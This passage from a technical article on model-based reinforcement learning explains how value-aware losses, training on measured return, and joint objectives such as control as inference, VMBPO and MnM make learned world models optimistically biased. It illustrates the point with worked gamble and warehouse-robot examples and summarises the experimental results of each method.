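$$0.2(1-q) + 0.8q = (q-0.2)^2 + q(1-q) + 0.16$$

The first term on the right is the IterVAML loss, which is lowest when the model is correct. The second is the variance of the model's predictions, which training can reduce by making the model more certain. The total is the same as for the improper loss in the earlier corridor example, so training again pushes $q$ to 0. This biases the model toward the more likely outcome, whether that outcome is good or bad.

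The correction, called CVAML, estimates the variance from at least two model samples and subtracts it, which leaves a minimum at $q = 0.2$. The double-sampling problem in residual updates is harder to solve because the extra sample has to come from the environment.

A related defect affects the value function when the MuZero loss trains it through sampled states. Suppose the model is perfect. Whether it samples a successful trip or a failed one, the recorded trip used for comparison succeeded only a fifth of the time, so the average target for both the success state and the failure state is 0.2. Training therefore makes the value too low for the success state and too high for the failure state. Subtracting the variance cannot guarantee correct values for individual states, so Voelcker and colleagues recommend using CVAML for the model and an ordinary temporal-difference loss for the value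 function.

They also proved that a deterministic model can be enough for one-step value predictions in a random environment, if the state space has no gaps and values change continuously. Some state must then have exactly the average value, and the model can predict that state even if the robot could never reach it next. But many agents add a loss that pulls a deterministic model toward the average next state. In the loading-bay example, the average distance is five steps. A state at that distance has a value of 0.59, while the average value is 0.67. This loss and the value loss agree in general only if value is a linear function of the state, plus a constant.

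In tests on 1,000 small random environments, CVAML generally gave the lowest value errors except when outcomes were nearly deterministic. On harder simulated control tasks, calibration clearly improved results with the MuZero-style loss for humanoid bodies but made less difference for dog-like ones. Models that sampled their predictions did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that sampling predictions makes it harder for the agent to exploit the model's errors.

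### Reward prediction in a video model

Most of these experiments measured task performance or the size of value errors. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) instead examines what a model predicts. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model, based on Dreamer 4, on videos of 200 simulated tasks. The paper is mainly about gaps in the training data, but it also directly compares training with and without reward prediction.

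Both versions started from the same pretrained model and trained its dynamics for 30,000 more steps. One version also learned to predict observed rewards, with the gradients from this loss reaching the dynamics model. The other did not use rewards. The table gives averages over all 200 tasks on held-out data:

| Measure | Better if | Without reward | With reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of reconstructed images (dB) | Higher | 35.67 | 35.68 |
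| Error with shuffled actions, relative to real ones | Higher | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| Gain in rollout quality over repeating the last frame (dB) | Higher | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Change in a predicted state after decoding and re-encoding | Lower | 1.306 | 1.318 |
| Instability while generating a prediction | Lower | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Disagreement between random seeds | Lower | 0.515 | 0.510 |

Rollouts were slightly better with reward prediction, but the model became slightly less sensitive to actions. Hansen and Wang report no significant difference overall. The experiment suggests that learning to predict reward does little harm to a large video model, at least during brief extra training.

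The experiment cannot show whether the reward gradients made the model optimistic, because none of the measures separates errors that raise predicted reward from other errors. If the model predicted that a robot never drops its parcel, image quality might hardly change, since a parcel covers few pixels. The experiment also did not include a return-maximizing gradient, as the reward loss only fitted observed rewards. The dataset contains true rewards and live simulators for every task, so researchers could use it to compare the rewards a model predicts with the rewards the same actions earn in the simulator.

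## Training the model on the measured results of acting

Value-aware losses still fit a world model to observed outcomes. Some designers instead update the model's parameters $\phi$ in the direction that raises the return the agent measures by acting. Predicting a better outcome does not raise measured return, so a change to the model helps only if it leads to a better action.

Let $\pi_\phi$ be the policy that results from planning with the model, and $J_{\text{env}}$ the average return this policy earns in the environment. The probability of a real sequence is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's transitions, and only the choices depend on $\phi$. The log-derivative trick therefore gives

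$$\nabla_\phi J_{\text{env}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{env}}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The gradient of predicted return contains $\log p_\phi(s' \mid s,a)$, through which training makes good outcomes more likely in the model. The gradient of measured return lacks this term, and the model is in effect part of the policy.

### The gamble with measured payoffs

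Consider again the gamble that pays 1 with true probability 0.2, and the safe option that pays 0.3. Suppose an agent whose model gives winning a probability $q$ gambles with probability

$$\pi_q(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q-0.3)/0.05}}$$

Each gamble earns 0.1 less on average than the safe option, so the measured return is $0.3 - 0.1\,\pi_q(\text{gamble})$.

| Model's win probability $q$ | Chance of gambling | Average measured return | Slope of measured return in $q$ |
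|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.300 | −0.005 |
| 0.2 (true) | 12% | 0.288 | −0.21 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0.250 | −0.50 |
| 0.447 | 95% | 0.205 | −0.095 |
| 0.9 | 99.999% | 0.200 | −0.00001 |

Earlier, training on predicted return with an optimism weight of 1 left $q$ at 0.447, which is too high. An agent with that belief gambles 95% of the time and earns a return of 0.205. The gradient of measured return then lowers $q$, because the overestimate leads to a bad action with a poor result.

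This correction relies on the 5% of trials in which the agent takes the safe option and earns more than usual. At $q = 0.9$ the agent takes the safe option about six times in a million, so the false belief can last a very long time. A predictive loss would correct it much faster, because every lost gamble is evidence against it. The slope of the average log-likelihood at $q = 0.9$ is −7.8.

Training also keeps lowering $q$ past the true probability of winning. At $q = 0.2$ the agent still gambles 12% of the time, and a lower $q$ reduces that share, so training pushes $q$ toward 0. If the true probability were 0.4, gambling would be the better choice, every slope would change sign, and training would push $q$ toward 1. The agent would come to believe that a gamble it wins 40% of the time always pays off. This belief is too optimistic, but it makes the agent choose the better option more reliably.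 Training on measured return thus makes the model exaggerate the difference between good and bad actions, whether that requires a $q$ that is too high or too low.

If the agent always takes the option with the higher predicted payoff, every $q$ below 0.3 earns the same return, so training does not favor any of these values over the others. But the value of $q$ matters when the task changes. If the safe option later pays only 0.1, an agent with $q = 0.2$ will correctly switch to the gamble, but an agent with $q = 0$ will keep taking the safe option.

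### Value iteration networks

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a planner into a neural network, so that training on actions could shape the model used for planning. Value iteration is a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of every state:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} p_\phi(s' \mid s,a)\,V_n(s')\Big]$$

On a grid map, the sum over neighbouring squares is a convolution, and the maximum over actions is a pooling layer. Repeating these layers $K$ times performs $K$ rounds of planning. A program can backpropagate through all of them to the predicted rewards and transitions.

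Tamar and colleagues assume only that there is some model whose best plan is useful in the real task, even if the model's rewards and transitions differ from the real ones. In their grid worlds, the same transition filter applied to every square, so the model could not represent an obstacle blocking a move. The network instead learned a strongly negative reward at obstacles. This led the planner to produce good plans that went around obstacles, even though its transition model wrongly treated those squares as passable.

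This compensation can fail. According to *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021), value iteration networks do not completely learn to forbid impossible moves and often get trapped in local minima of the value function and stop moving.

Most of the original experiments used imitation, which trains the network to match an expert's actions. Those actions are a grounded target, but they are not a return. An appendix reports reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. On new 16×16 maps, the value iteration network scored 82.5% and an ordinary convolutional network 33.1%. On 8×8 maps, the scores were 90.9% and 86.9%. Training a learned model with the gradient of measured return can therefore still produce a planner that works on unfamiliar maps. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) later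 adapted the planning module for wider use in reinforcement learning.

Another test compared end-to-end training with prediction on the task of finding paths across Mars from overhead images. The value iteration network, trained end to end on the shortest paths, succeeded 84.8% of the time. A planner succeeded 90.3% of the time when its map came from a classifier trained to predict which patches were obstacles. Training that classifier required true obstacle labels, which the value iteration network did not need.

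### Differentiable control

Robots that move continuously often use model-predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly computes the sequence of commands with the lowest predicted cost and executes only the first. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) showed how to pass a gradient through this process to the controller's costs and dynamics. At the best plan, no small permitted change to the commands lowers the predicted cost. This condition must still hold after a small change in the dynamics, so it determines how the plan must shift. The program can therefore compute the gradient with one additional pass of a similar solver, without retracing every step of the search.

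Suppose the warehouse robot must stop at a loading bay 30 metres away, and its model predicts that a command of size $a$ moves it $ka$ metres. The controller chooses $a = 30/k$. If the robot really moves $a$ metres, a model with $k = 1.25$ overestimates the movement, and the robot stops 6 metres short. Gradient descent on the measured squared distance from the bay then lowers $k$ toward the correct value of 1. The predicted distance from the bay is zero for every $k$, so training on it would not correct the model. Measured results can identify the correct $k$ because each value leads to a different action, whereas different beliefs could lead the gambler to the same action.

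Now suppose every command loses 3 metres to a slow start, so the robot moves $a - 3$ metres. No single value of $k$ is correct for every command. If the record contains only commands of size 10, each of which moved the robot 7 metres, a predictive loss gives $k = 0.7$. The controller then issues a command of 42.9, and the robot overshoots the bay by 9.9 metres. Training on the measured distance gives $k = 0.909$ and a command of 33, which stops the robot at the bay. This model overestimates the distance for a command of 10 by about 2 metres but correctly predicts the distance for the command of 33.

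Amos and colleagues found a similar advantage in imitation tasks with a pendulum and a pole on a cart. When their controller could not represent the expert exactly, training it on the expert's actions worked better than fitting its dynamics to observed motion. Their method assumes that the solver settles on a solution, but with neural-network dynamics it often does not, and the gradients are then usually wrong.

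*From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses a differentiable controller to produce the actions of an end-to-end policy. Ordinary equations often describe a vehicle's motion well enough, so the network supplies the costs and targets, which are harder to specify. The gradient therefore shapes the controller's objective more than its predictions.

### Optimal model design

Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, applied the idea to a full world model. They credit Joseph and colleagues (2013) with an earlier method that trained models for return without gradients. Their own method, optimal model design or OMD, has a two-level objective:

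$$\max_{\phi,\,Q}\; J_{\text{env}}(\pi_Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\phi}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ includes the reward model's parameters, and $\pi_Q$ is a policy that favours actions with high $Q$. The logarithm is a smooth substitute for the maximum over next actions. The constraint is the inner level, which computes the values that would be correct if the model were true. The outer level changes the model so that acting on those values yields a higher return in the environment.

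The outer gradient requires the derivative of $Q$ with respect to $\phi$, but no formula gives $Q$ directly. The implicit function theorem gives this derivative from the constraint that $Q$ satisfies. For example, if a state has one action and always leads back to itself, the constraint is $Q - \hat r - \gamma Q = 0$. Raising $\hat r$ by a small amount lowers the left side by the same amount, so $Q$ must rise by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount to bring the left side back to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $Q$ rises 10 times as much as $\hat r$.

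This also shows that a model can have an error that doesn't affect the measured return. Adding 1 to every predicted reward adds 10 to every $Q$ but leaves the policy unchanged. The outer gradient neither causes nor removes this inflation.

For neural networks, Nikishin and colleagues replaced the outer objective with the squared Bellman error on real transitions, because maximizing return directly required more samples. The value network learns from rewards and next states that the model generates. The program then computes how changing $\phi$ would have changed that update, and adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the error on real transitions. This loss corrects uniform inflation, because that inflation produces a Bellman error. But its targets are observed rewards plus bootstrapped values, so the larger experiments are only indirect evidence about training a model on measured return.

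One experiment tests the direct version in an environment with two states and two actions, where returns can be computed exactly. It limits the model's capacity by restricting the size of its parameters. When the model could no longer represent the environment, OMD achieved higher returns than a model fitted by likelihood.

In the larger experiments, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the researchers reduced the width of the model's hidden layers from the usual 32 units to between 1 and 12. OMD again did better than the likelihood method when the models were small. Even with a width of 1, one OMD run reached the best possible return of 500, although its model predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic positions. The model's next-state error was higher than that of an untrained model with random parameters. The likelihood model of the same size used its capacity to predict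 fluctuations in velocity, and its agent got a lower return. OMD also did better when the researchers added between 16 and 512 random numbers to the state, and it had similar advantages on the half-cheetah task.

These models were badly wrong, but prediction errors alone do not show whether the models were biased toward high reward. One reason for concern is that OMD's value estimates tended to be too high, and its returns fell in an ablation that removed double Q-learning, which uses two value networks to limit overestimation. Nikishin and colleagues conjecture that training a model to maximize return amplifies the overestimates that come from taking maxima over noisy values. The ablation covered only OMD agents, so it cannot separate that effect from ordinary overestimation.

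### Decision-focused learning

Operations researchers face the same problem when a prediction feeds into a planning program, such as one that turns predicted travel times into a route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, train the predictor on the decision error it causes. If $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat c$ the predicted costs and $z^*(\hat c)$ the cheapest decision according to the prediction, the loss is

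$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top z^*(\hat c) - c^\top z^*(c)$$

The loss is the extra true cost of acting on the predicted parameters instead of the true ones. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) explains that the aim is to allow errors on unimportant parameters while keeping the decision close to optimal.

If a programmer mistakenly scores the decision by its predicted cost, $\hat c^\top z^*(\hat c)$, instead of its actual cost, the model can improve its score by predicting costs that are too low. The following table compares the two scores for a robot choosing between corridor A, which takes 10 minutes, and corridor B, which takes 12.

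| Predicted minutes for A and B | Choice | Squared error | Extra true cost | Predicted cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 and 6 | A | 61 | 0 | 5 |
| 11.1 and 11 | B | 2.2 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 and 1 | B | 121 | 2 | 1 |

The extra true cost is zero for both predictions that lead to corridor A, however inaccurate they are. The predicted cost is lowest for the last prediction, even though it is the least accurate and leads to the slower corridor. The gradient of the predicted cost is 1 for the chosen corridor and 0 for the other, so every update lowers the predicted time of the corridor the robot already prefers. A robot that starts with the third prediction would keep choosing B and predict shorter and shorter trips. *Smart Predict–then–Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) uses decision-focused training for investments. Minimizing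 predicted cost in that setting would train a model to forecast enormous profits on whatever it bought.

The correct loss is hard to minimize because it is flat except where the decision changes. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) describes it as typically nonconvex and possibly discontinuous. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore introduced a convex substitute called SPO+. Its gradient compares the best decision under the true costs with the best decision under $2\hat c - c$. For the third prediction, $2\hat c - c$ is 12.2 minutes for A and 10 for B, which favours B, so the update lowers the predicted time for A and raises the one for B. The updates stop once B's predicted time exceeds A's by at least a minute, half the true difference. Only the difference matters, so training could stop at predictions of 5 and 7 minutes or at 50 and 52.

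The scale of the predictions can still affect learning. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) shows that if the predicted costs are much larger than the true costs, they dominate when the two are combined. Training then amounts to imitating the best decision, and the size of the true costs no longer matters.

Unlike learning by trial and error, decision-focused learning uses data that include the true costs of the options the program did not choose. It can therefore correct a confident false belief about corridor B without waiting for the robot to try corridor A. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's experiments on shortest paths and portfolios, the gains were largest when the prediction model could not represent the true relationship, which agrees with the results for OMD.

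### The dispute over end-to-end training

The commenter who objected to Byrnes's ocean example was defending end-to-end training, in which a gradient from the final score updates every layer of a network, including its first visual layer. Byrnes pointed out that an Atari agent's score comes from outside the agent. In the later comments on *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, the commenter replied that using a reward that depends only on signals from inside the brain "doesn't change anything at all, still works", as long as it approximates the ideal reward reasonably well. A reward for an A+ would then improve the cortex's reading of report cards, because reading them correctly helps the cortex predict and obtain the reward.

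That assumption is the weak point. If parents pay a child for good grades, the reward depends on the real marks, so the child gains nothing by misreading them. If the reward depends on the cortex's own reading, Byrnes's original objection still applies. The internal reward may approximate the ideal one at first, but training can then change the part of the brain that computes it. The Atari agents and value iteration networks show that end-to-end training can work with an external reward, but not that it can work with a reward the trained model helps to compute.

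According to the commenter, end-to-end training should help most when a small model is trained on one narrow task, because this concentrates its limited capacity on the relevant features. Larger models and more general tasks favour predictive learning. The OMD results with very small models fit the first part of this explanation. The commenter also agreed with Byrnes that prediction trains much of the brain's sensory cortex, and disagreed mainly about whether reward would break it.

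Byrnes's other argument was that an Atari agent can learn from a fatal mistake but an animal cannot. When delusional beliefs about its situation lead the agent into a snake pit and it dies, it starts the next attempt with weights that correspond to better beliefs. Byrnes asked how end-to-end training could work in a single life that starts from random weights, in a partly unknown environment that can kill the learner and provides no dense, reliable reward. The commenter agreed that the Atari agent, unlike an animal, learns across lifetimes as well as within them, and that learning from external reward is inefficient, but did not name a system for which end-to-end training had worked under those conditions.

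This argument shows that training on measured return can be dangerous, but not that it makes the model's beliefs optimistic. A robot can correct many false beliefs without serious damage. If it overrates the gamble, it loses 0.1 per attempt on average and can improve its estimate within its lifetime. If it wrongly expects to survive driving down a staircase, it breaks on the first attempt, and the resulting update can help only its successor. With a predictive loss, it might have learned about the stairs by watching a parcel fall down them.

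## Single objectives that train model and policy together

Value-aware losses and training on measured return both adjust a model to serve the policy better. Another family of methods derives the model and the policy together from one calculation. These methods assume that the agent has succeeded, then infer what it did and how the environment responded. The inferred events are more favorable than real ones, and this optimism appears even if no gradient of return reaches the model.

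### Planning by assuming success

Levine sets out the basic version, known as control as inference. It adds to each step a variable $O_t$, which equals 1 if the step is "optimal" and does so with probability $\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$. A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative, which a designer can arrange by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. To plan, the agent assumes that every step was optimal and uses Bayes' rule to infer its actions. The probability of a sequence $\tau$ becomes

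$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is its probability in the environment when the agent acts at random.

Let $V(s)$ be the logarithm of the probability that every step from state $s$ onward is optimal, and $Q(s,a)$ the same quantity once the agent has chosen action $a$. The current step contributes a factor of $\exp(r)$, and the remaining steps contribute the average of $\exp V(s')$ over the possible next states. Taking logarithms gives

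$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\exp V(s')\big]$$

Ordinary planning uses $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ instead. The two are equal when the next state is certain or all possible next states have the same value. Otherwise the version with the exponential is larger, because the exponential gives high-value next states more weight in the average.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a steep ramp to the loading bay. It arrives safely one time in ten, for a reward of 0, and otherwise falls, for a reward of −100. The average reward is −90, but the formula gives $\log(0.1 + 0.9e^{-100})$, which is about −2.3. A safe detour with a reward of −5 therefore scores lower than the ramp. If the reward for a fall were −1,000 instead of −100, the ramp's score would still be about −2.3.

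The inferred transition probabilities show where the error comes from:

$$p(s' \mid s,a,O_{1:T}=1) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\,\exp V(s')}{\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[\exp V(s')]}$$

On the ramp, the probability of a fall drops from 0.9 to almost zero. Levine describes this as assuming that the agent can control the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty that grows as those dynamics depart from the true ones. An agent that could influence chance even slightly would use that influence to keep its risky actions from ending in disaster.

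This use of Bayes' rule is correct, since a robot that reached the bay without a penalty did not fall. The mistake is to treat an inference about successful trips as a forecast of the next trip. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls the problem "optimistic inference", and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

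A filter on the training data can have the same effect. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies agents that learn to imitate only the actions in their successful attempts. Suppose a robot uses two corridors equally often and gets through corridor A on 30% of its attempts and corridor B on 20%. Corridor A accounts for 60% of its successful trips, so imitating those trips raises the success rate from 25% to 26%. Russo proves that exact imitation of this kind never lowers the success rate.

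The successful trips also contain what Russo calls "lucky draws" from the environment, which the new policy cannot reproduce. A transition model fitted to those trips would predict that both corridors always let the robot through. This bias would come entirely from selecting only successful trips, since every target would be an observed outcome and log loss is a proper scoring rule. It would disappear only if the environment were deterministic.

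### Holding chance fixed

Levine's repair uses variational inference, which searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to the inferred distribution. The family here consists of sequences in which the policy can vary but the starting state and the transitions keep their true probabilities. The agent then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

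which is the expected reward plus a bonus for varied actions, the same combination that soft actor-critic uses. The backup becomes $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and the ramp scores −90. The value function still takes a soft maximum over actions, which does no harm because the agent really does choose those.

The repair depends on the restriction to true transitions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) examines an approximation that lacks this restriction, and its optimal dynamics are biased toward high-value successor states.

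*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) avoids the problem by inferring only the policy. It averages each policy's return over chance outcomes before taking the exponential to get the policy's weight, so conditioning cannot alter the probabilities of those outcomes. For the gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, control as inference averages the exponentials and gives a weight of $0.2e + 0.8 = 1.34$, while Tolpin's method gives $e^{0.2} = 1.22$. The safe option, which returns 0.3, has a weight of 1.35 under both.

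Neither repair accounts for what the agent has yet to learn about its environment. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, object that $\exp(r)$ ignores this uncertainty, so the "posteriors" of control as inference have no connection to the true ones. Their example is a chain of $L$ states whose last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each step along the chain gives a small negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point. An agent trained with soft Q-learning, a standard method from this family, leaves with probability one half at each state, so the expected number of attempts before it reaches the end grows at least as fast as $2^L$. Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one possible environment per attempt and acts as if it were real, needs two attempts on average. Optimism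 about an unexplored reward can thus be useful, but conditioning on success instead makes the agent optimistic about random outcomes whose probabilities it already knows.

### VMBPO leaves the dynamics free

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, left the dynamics free on purpose, because they wanted a single objective that would improve the model and the policy together. Let $q(s' \mid s,a)$ be the learned model, $p$ the true dynamics, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_q$ its replacement. Their method, VMBPO, maximizes

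$$\mathbb{E}_{q,\pi_q}\left[\sum_t \beta\, r(s_t,a_t) - \log\frac{\pi_q(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} - \log\frac{q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}\right]$$

where $\beta$ scales the rewards. The last term penalizes the model for departing from the true dynamics, but it does not forbid the departure. The best model is proportional to $p(s' \mid s,a)\exp V(s')$, which is the same distorted distribution that Levine's repair rules out.

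The program trains this model on real transitions, by maximizing a weighted log-likelihood:

$$\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in D} \exp\big(\beta r + V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)\,\log q(s' \mid s,a)$$

Chow and colleagues describe the weights as a way to focus on regions with higher expected future return. But each weight also depends on which outcome occurred. For the gamble with $\beta = 1$, each win gets a weight of 2.02 and each loss 0.74, so the model learns a win probability of 0.40 instead of 0.2. This is the same bias as when a training loss counts wins twice, even though every target is a recorded outcome.

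VMBPO also subtracts an estimate of $\log(q/p)$ from the values it learns, which corrects only part of the error. The distorted model alone would value the gamble at 0.40. The subtraction lowers this to $\log 1.34 = 0.295$, still above the true average of 0.2. Raising $\beta$ to 10 and dividing the result by 10 gives 0.84.

Chow and colleagues call their objective a lower bound, and it is one, but on the log-probability of optimality. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, point out that this quantity is itself an upper bound on $\beta$ times the expected return. For small $\beta$,

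$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[R]$$

The agent therefore gets credit for variance and may accept a lower average return in exchange for a wider spread.

This was hardly visible in the original tests. VMBPO had the highest average final return on four of six simulated control tasks, but its lead over MBPO, which fits its model by maximum likelihood, was often small compared with the variation between runs. On the half-cheetah task, VMBPO averaged 10,712 and MBPO 10,652, with standard deviations of about 1,270 and 900. That simulator is deterministic, so a risk-seeking agent has little randomness to exploit.

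### A lower bound on return

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted a shared objective that could never exceed the return the agent would really earn. They drop the exponential and treat the return itself as proportional to the probability of success, which requires positive rewards. In a one-step problem with return $R$, the derivation takes one line:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R] = \log \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p}{q}R\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log R + \log\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

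The equality holds because the model's samples are reweighted to match the true probabilities. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Maximizing $\log \mathbb{E}[R]$ is equivalent to maximizing $\mathbb{E}[R]$, so taking the logarithm outside the average doesn't make the objective risk-averse or risk-seeking.

Suppose an action returns 3 with true probability 0.2 and otherwise returns 1, so its average return is 1.4. The table shows the objective for several models. The last column is the exponential of the objective, which converts it back into a return.

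| Model's probability of 3 | Average return in the model | Objective | Return guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.223 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 (true) | 1.40 | 0.220 | 1.25 |
| 0.43 | 1.86 | 0.336 | 1.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 0.047 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −0.511 | 0.60 |

The best model more than doubles the odds of the good outcome, raising its probability to 0.43. Beyond that, the penalty $\log(p/q)$ grows faster than the predicted return. With this model the objective equals $\log 1.4$, the logarithm of the true average, while the correct model gives a looser bound. The model is optimistic even though the objective is not, because an agent that planned with the model and left out the penalty would expect 1.86 instead of 1.4.

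The same arithmetic shows how VMBPO can overestimate the average reward. Suppose the rewards are $\log 3 = 1.10$ and 0, so the true average is $0.2 \times 1.10 = 0.22$. With $\beta = 1$, VMBPO learns the same model as before, with a probability of 0.43 for the better outcome, and has the same objective value, 0.336. This value was exactly the logarithm of the average return, 1.4, in the earlier example, but it is about 50% too high as an estimate of the average reward here. A VMBPO agent would therefore choose this gamble over a certain reward of 0.3, even though the gamble's average reward is only 0.22.

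For longer sequences, Eysenbach and colleagues replace each reward with

$$\tilde r_t = (1-\gamma)\log\frac{r_t}{1-\gamma} + \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the environment and the model give to the next state. They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every model $q$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r_t\right]$$

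If every reward is 1 and the model is correct, both sides equal $\log(1/(1-\gamma))$. The bound is looser when rewards vary between steps, because it averages their logarithms. A policy that maximizes a loose bound may not have the highest return, though its return will be at least as high as the bound guarantees.

The optimal model gives each sequence the probability

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\int p(\tau')\,R(\tau')\,d\tau'}$$

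The proof of this formula covers a more complicated bound, which uses a learned discount schedule and can reach equality. The model may then need to take earlier steps into account, because the boost for a lucky outcome depends on what the agent has already collected. For example, a reward of 2 triples a return of 1 but adds only a fifth to a return of 10. Eysenbach and colleagues did not have an algorithm for maximizing this more complicated bound.

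The formula also determines how optimistic the model becomes. Multiplying all returns by 10 doesn't change the optimism, unlike in training with an optimism weight $\alpha$, but adding or subtracting a constant can change it greatly. If we add 10 to the returns of 3 and 1, making them 13 and 11, the best model gives the better outcome a probability of 0.23, close to the truth. If we instead subtract 0.999, making them 2.001 and 0.001, it gives 0.998. Since rewards have to be positive, a designer who shifts them to make them positive also sets the strength of the bias, perhaps without noticing.

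### The classifier and the updates

Computing the penalty requires the true probability $p$, which the agent does not know. MnM therefore trains a classifier $C$ to tell real transitions from those the model generates, using equal numbers of each. The ideal classifier outputs $p/(p+q)$, so $C/(1-C)$ equals $p/q$. In the example with a model probability of 0.43, the better outcome makes up 20% of real transitions and 43% of generated ones. The ideal classifier gives it a 32% chance of being real, and $\log(0.32/0.68)$ recovers the penalty of about −0.76.

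The algorithm then alternates between updates. The policy learns inside the model from the augmented rewards $\tilde r$, while the model maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}\left[V(s') + \log\frac{C(s,a,s')}{1-C(s,a,s')}\right]$$

The first term gives the model's parameters a return-maximizing gradient. The second trains the model to generate transitions that the classifier classifies as real, as in a generative adversarial network. MnM differs from simply adding predicted return to a model's loss because it also lowers the policy's reward for reaching outcomes that the model makes too likely.

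The guarantee requires an ideal classifier. If the classifier in the example could not distinguish real transitions from generated ones at all, its penalty would always be 0. The model could then predict a return of 3 with certainty, and the supposed bound would be more than twice the true average.

### Gridworld and wind experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues first used small environments in which they could calculate the correct answers. In one, an agent crosses a 10×10 grid to a goal while random noise pushes it in every direction with equal probability. In MnM's optimistic model, the noise pushes the agent toward the goal. The MnM agent learned the real task faster than VMBPO, and faster than Q-learning with a perfect model. The researchers calculated the optimistic model directly from the true dynamics and the learned values, so this comparison is evidence that optimism can help an agent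 learn, but it doesn't show that the agent could have learned such a model from data.

They then moved the goal to three other places and ran Q-learning with the old model. For two of the new goals, it did about as well as with the true dynamics. The third was harder to reach, and only the agent with the optimistic model succeeded. The bias did no visible damage when the task changed, although three goals in one small grid are a limited test.

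Another grid contained obstacles, and the model had to make the same predictions for every state in a 3×3 block, so it predicted some chance of moving through walls. The classifier classified these transitions as unrealistic, the penalty lowered their reward, and the agent reached the goal by staying away from the obstacles. Without the classifier term, the agent tried to go through a wall and failed. Here the penalty kept the agent from exploiting errors caused by the model's limited resolution rather than by optimism.

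On a three-state problem, MnM learned to move left, while VMBPO learned to move right. Moving right leads to a slightly higher reward, but wind blows the agent out of the right-hand state half the time, so moving left earns more on average. In a gridworld test, MnM's objective always stayed below the logarithm of the true expected return, while VMBPO's overestimated the return.

### The version that ran on simulated robots

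On larger control tasks, the penalty hindered learning because it discourages the policy from going where the model is inaccurate, which is often where the agent has most to learn. Adding it reduced performance on a drawer-opening task. "Mismatched No More" therefore uses a variant called MnM-approx. Its model still trains on values and the classifier, but its policy maximizes the plain reward $r$, without the penalty or the logarithm.

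The lower bound no longer applies to what this policy maximizes. In the example with returns of 3 and 1, if only the penalty were removed, the policy's estimate would be 1.86 for an action worth 1.4. Removing the logarithm also changes the model. The model's loss now contains ordinary values, so with an ideal classifier the best model is proportional to $p\exp V$, as in VMBPO. This model gives the better outcome a probability of 0.65, which raises the policy's estimate to 2.30. Good results with MnM-approx are therefore evidence about the model's training objective, but provide little evidence about the theorem.

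MnM-approx performed about as well as MBPO on three locomotion tasks and better than VMBPO. It outperformed MBPO on all four tasks with a simulated robotic claw, where contact makes the dynamics hard to predict, and outperformed model-free soft actor-critic on two of them.

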